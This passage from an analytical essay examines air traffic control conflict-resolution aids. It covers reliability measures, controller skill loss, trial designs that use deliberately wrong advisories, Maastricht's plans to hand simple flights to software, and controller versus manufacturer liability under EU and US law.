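where $H$ is the number of conflicts the tool detects, $M$ the number it misses, $FA$ the number of false alarms and $CR$ the number of safe pairs it correctly leaves alone. Twenty aircraft make 190 pairs. If two pairs are in conflict and the tool flags both, along with two safe pairs, its reliability is 188/190, or 99 per cent. Without credit for the 186 safe pairs it left alone, the figure is 50 per cent. Rein and colleagues had this problem with the FAA's own detector, which was comfortably above the threshold by the generous count and below it by the strict one.

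In any case, 65 per cent is a threshold for average performance, and it would be a dangerous target for safety. Let $m$ be the share of conflicts that controllers overlook when working alone, $r$ the share the aid flags, and $m'$ the share of unflagged conflicts that controllers overlook when they have the aid. If they deal with everything it flags, the aid reduces the number of missed conflicts only when

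$$(1-r)\,m'<m.$$

If controllers working alone overlook one conflict in 1,000, and controllers with an aid overlook half of the conflicts it fails to flag, the aid must flag more than 99.8 per cent of all conflicts to reduce the number overlooked. These figures are invented, but they show how an aid can help on average and still leave more conflicts unresolved.

Imperfect resolution aids can still be useful. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017), in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, concluded that these aids help in both lighter and heavier traffic if their reliability is above a threshold. In a related paper, *Transparency* (2017), the same group reported benefits for professional controllers as well as novices.

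### Losing the skill to judge

Controllers who seldom resolve conflicts may lose some of the skill they need to judge an advisory. The evidence for this among working controllers is mostly indirect. Procter and Rouncefield cite several warnings about it, including one in *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), which Smith, Roth and colleagues wrote for the FAA. The danger is greatest if controllers only supervise. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles, keeping some hands-on controlling, and teaching controllers how the software works and where it fails.

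The pandemic is a rough comparison, because controllers lost practice even though nothing was automated. Hendrickx, who heads air traffic management development at Maastricht, notes that screen work became boring and that the centre used high-intensity training to keep controllers competent. Simulator sessions could do the same for controllers who use an aid, but they would take up some of the staff time the aid was meant to save.

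### How to test whether controllers accept the right advice

Suppose a share $p$ of advisories is wrong, and a controller accepts a share $a$ of the correct ones and $b$ of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate is

$$(1-p)\,a+p\,b.$$

Every advisory in MUFASA worked, so $p$ was zero and the experiment could not be used to estimate $b$. One controller might accept 95 per cent of advisories regardless of quality, while another accepts 95 per cent of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. If every advisory is correct, both have an acceptance rate of 95 per cent. If one in 20 is wrong, the first controller's rate stays at 95 per cent and the second's drops to about 90. A provider that rewarded high acceptance would therefore favour the controller who accepts advisories regardless of quality.

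A trial therefore has to include wrong advisories and report $a$ and $b$ separately. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* treats disuse and misuse as the two risks of imperfect advice. An aid can reduce one while increasing the other, and a single score for both would hide that trade-off.

Choosing how many wrong advisories to include in a trial is difficult. If controllers rejected all of 29 wrong advisories, the trial would show with 95 per cent confidence that they accept fewer than one in ten, assuming their judgements were independent. With one advisory in 20 wrong, that takes 580 advisories, or about 150 hours at the pace of the FAA's 1992 test. Making a larger share wrong would shorten the trial, but controllers would soon become suspicious. The alternative is to recruit 29 controllers and give each a single wrong advisory after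 a long run of good ones. This is expensive, but it measures the response to a first failure, which matters most in service.

*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes a simulation with some of these features. Participants worked for eight minutes with a high level of automation, including a conflict solver, then eight with ordinary tools, then eight with the high level of automation again, this time with malfunctions. There were usually more than 15 aircraft and up to three conflicts at once. The design would have two weaknesses as a test of over-reliance: eight minutes is too short to form a habit, and the malfunctions always came last, so their effects are hard to separate from those of practice and fatigue.

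The planted errors should also be of more than one kind. A controller can see on a solution-space display that 3 degrees right is inside the blocked wedge, but a descent into a level that a colleague has just promised to another aircraft looks fine on the screen. If the aid has a checker, it will stop most geometric errors before they reach the controller, so a trial should concentrate on errors the checker would pass, such as those caused by old radar data. Some of these are impossible to spot, and the trial should establish which, because training will not help with them.

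Each planted error needs two comparison groups. One should get a correct advisory for the same traffic, to show whether the controllers given the wrong advisory were judging the advice or just finding the traffic difficult. The other should work without the aid. If that group also sends aircraft B into the occupied level, the aid did not cause the mistake. Asking some controllers for their own solution before they see the advisory would help separate reliance from agreement.

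### Maastricht's alternative to gradual automation

All these remedies assume that controllers will keep judging the software's decisions one by one. Maastricht's planners doubt that this can last. EUROCONTROL's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019) describes three stages they expect if the centre automates one task after another. At first, tools help controllers decide. Later, the software makes most decisions and controllers monitor them. Finally, the software runs by itself. The planners consider the middle stage inevitable if automation proceeds this way, and they want to avoid it.

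One plan is to automate simple traffic fully, first in restricted conditions and then in wider ones. Controllers would still handle complex traffic in their own style, with software to support their decisions. For simple traffic, they would be "barely in the loop", unaware of some of the software's decisions and not required to monitor them. The planners reason that people perform badly when they have too little to do, so it is better to take the simple flights away from them altogether.

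The plan assumes that controllers already don't follow every aircraft all the time, which is hard to dispute. It also assumes that ARGOS, Maastricht's prototype, can bring a controller back into the loop when necessary, which is doubtful given how slowly people in the experiments recovered from failures.

It also depends on identifying which flights are simple. About 80 per cent of Maastricht's traffic climbs or descends, so a simple flight cannot be defined just as a level one. The centre ran an experiment and trained a model to predict whether a flight is simple and identify the factors that make it so. By October 2019 it had first results, but the model still needed more training and testing.

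De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, describe how controllers and software might share a sector. They call a flight basic if it needs little monitoring or thought. In the 1990s, researchers proposed setting aside flights that need no action, but this saved little work because controllers already paid them little attention. De Rooij and colleagues therefore want the software to take some flights that do need instructions.

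In an earlier simulation, six controllers could hand individual flights to the software and take them back. The arrangement was workable and the controllers accepted it, but they did not delegate the flights the researchers had expected. They also seemed to pay less attention to the flights they had delegated, as if they had dropped them from their mental picture of the traffic. Delegation is meant to relieve controllers in this way, but the reduced attention becomes a problem when a delegated flight conflicts with one the controller has kept.

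Suppose the software has aircraft B and the controller has aircraft A. The software turns B 3 degrees left to pass behind A, which would give 5.9 NM. At the same moment the controller turns A 8 degrees right to pass behind B, which would give 5.3 NM. Each turn works alone, but together they bring the aircraft within about 2.2 NM of each other. The system needs a rule about who moves. De Rooij and colleagues list three possibilities:

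- The controller resolves the conflict, or hands over the second flight as well.
- The software proposes a solution, which takes effect either when the controller accepts it or unless the controller objects.
- The software steers its own flight around the controller's, which saves work but may give a poorer solution.

Mixed pairs, with one aircraft under the controller and the other under the software, could be common. If each has ten of 20 aircraft, each has 45 pairs entirely its own, and the other 100 are mixed. The aircraft in most mixed pairs will never come near each other, especially if the software has the easy flights, but somebody has to be responsible for checking them. If the software fails, the controller gets back ten aircraft at once and has to consider 145 pairs that were not entirely theirs before.

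Hendrickx promises controllers less routine work, and less stress even with more traffic, but a shift made up entirely of difficult traffic could be more tiring than one with easy spells. New controllers would also have fewer simple conflicts to learn on. A simulator study with six controllers cannot settle either point.

### Who answers for an accepted advisory

In De Rooij and colleagues' scheme, the controller remains ultimately responsible for every flight in the sector, including those the software directs. This makes the scheme easier to introduce under current rules, but it also makes controllers responsible for flights they have been encouraged to stop watching.

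An aid that only advises has a milder form of the same problem. The controller issues the clearance and so usually answers for it. In MUFASA, controllers took about five seconds to respond to an advisory. If B is one of ten aircraft, moving it affects nine pairs, which few people could check properly in that time. Responsibility for safety ends up with controllers and pilots, according to the ARIBA Consortium's *ATM system safety criticality Raises Issues in Balancing Actors responsibility* (1999). The National Academies, which advise the US government, likewise expected controllers to remain responsible as automation increased, and considered some system failures inevitable.

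The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) has long held that the controller must remain the key element of the system and keep overall control of it. It wants controllers' legal responsibilities clearly defined wherever they work with automation. It also holds that controllers should not be liable for incidents caused by inaccurate data if they could not check it. Hendrickx reports that controllers at Maastricht have been involved from the start and that automation is open for discussion, though he gives a manager's account, not a union's.

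Maastricht's developers have begun a legal case for ARGOS, a structured study of who could be liable for what, using a SESAR method. Hendrickx summarises the expected change as a shift in liability from operators to organisations and producers, and from negligence to defectiveness. Negligence depends on whether the controller took reasonable care in accepting the advisory, while defectiveness depends on whether the software was as safe as people were entitled to expect, whatever the controller did. His slides include no finding on how far liability would shift.

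### How far the law is settled

National law, not European Union law, governs the liability of service providers and the prosecution of individuals when a bad clearance causes an accident. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. A controller at the Swiss provider Skyguide had been working alone while the on-screen conflict alert was out of service for maintenance. A German court held the German state liable in 2006 because it had not validly delegated the airspace to Skyguide. A Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees in 2007, three of them managers. The controller had died by then, so the case does not show how the court would have judged the controller's own actions.

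EU rules on incident reporting protect staff from punishment by their employers for honest mistakes, but they leave national criminal law in place. A controller who accepts a bad advisory could still face prosecution in some countries.

The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence, and a mistake by someone else, such as a controller, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to them. A court may presume a defect where the technology makes one excessively hard to prove. The directive is a partial step towards the shift Hendrickx describes, but it concerns compensation and does not protect controllers from prosecution.

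American law puts more weight on the controller's conduct. People harmed by an FAA controller's negligence can sue the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but normally cannot sue the controller. They have to show that a government employee was negligent, because the act does not allow claims based on a defect alone. The government is also immune for many policy decisions, which might include the decision to adopt an aid. A claimant may therefore find it easiest to argue that the controller should have rejected the advisory. The manufacturer may have a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the manufacturer warned of dangers it knew about.

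Aviation policy defines duties more clearly than liability for damages. Under the FAA's AI roadmap, designers and developers are responsible for whether a system meets its requirements, and designers should set out which responsibilities belong to people, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The roadmap is guidance for approving aircraft systems and would not bind a court deciding who should compensate a passenger.

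### What liability does to acceptance

Controllers who may have to answer for an advisory have a good reason to reject one that is probably right but hard to verify. Their own solution may be no safer, but they can explain it afterwards. Some rejections that look like stubbornness in a trial could be this kind of caution. MUFASA could not have shown this, because its simulated conflicts carried no legal risk.

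Fear of liability can also make controllers rely on an aid too much. Once an aid logs every advisory, a controller who rejects one and then loses separation has to explain why. Controllers who worry about that may accept advice they doubt because of the rules rather than the display. A provider can reduce this pressure by stating that controllers don't have to justify rejecting an advisory, and by keeping individual acceptance rates out of performance reviews.

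Both pressures make checkable advice more valuable. If the aid shows that B will pass 5.9 NM from A and that the route is clear of other traffic, a controller can confirm the main facts and defend the decision later. The manufacturer also benefits, because it could use a log of the solver's input positions, the checker's result and the time the advisory appeared to determine whether the software or the data was at fault.

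Making advice easy to check may, however, shift blame back to the controller. If the display put the 3-degree right turn inside a blocked wedge, a court could reasonably ask why the controller accepted it. But if the radar data were 30 seconds old and every display showed the turn as safe, IFATCA's principle would excuse the controller, who had nothing to check the data against. The provider should decide who is responsible for what before the aid enters service. Its procedures could, for instance, require the controller to confirm that the advised level is free and that the advice doesn't conflict with an agreement with another sector, and make the provider and manufacturer answerable for the geometry and the data. The list of checks has to be short enough for a busy controller to complete in seconds.
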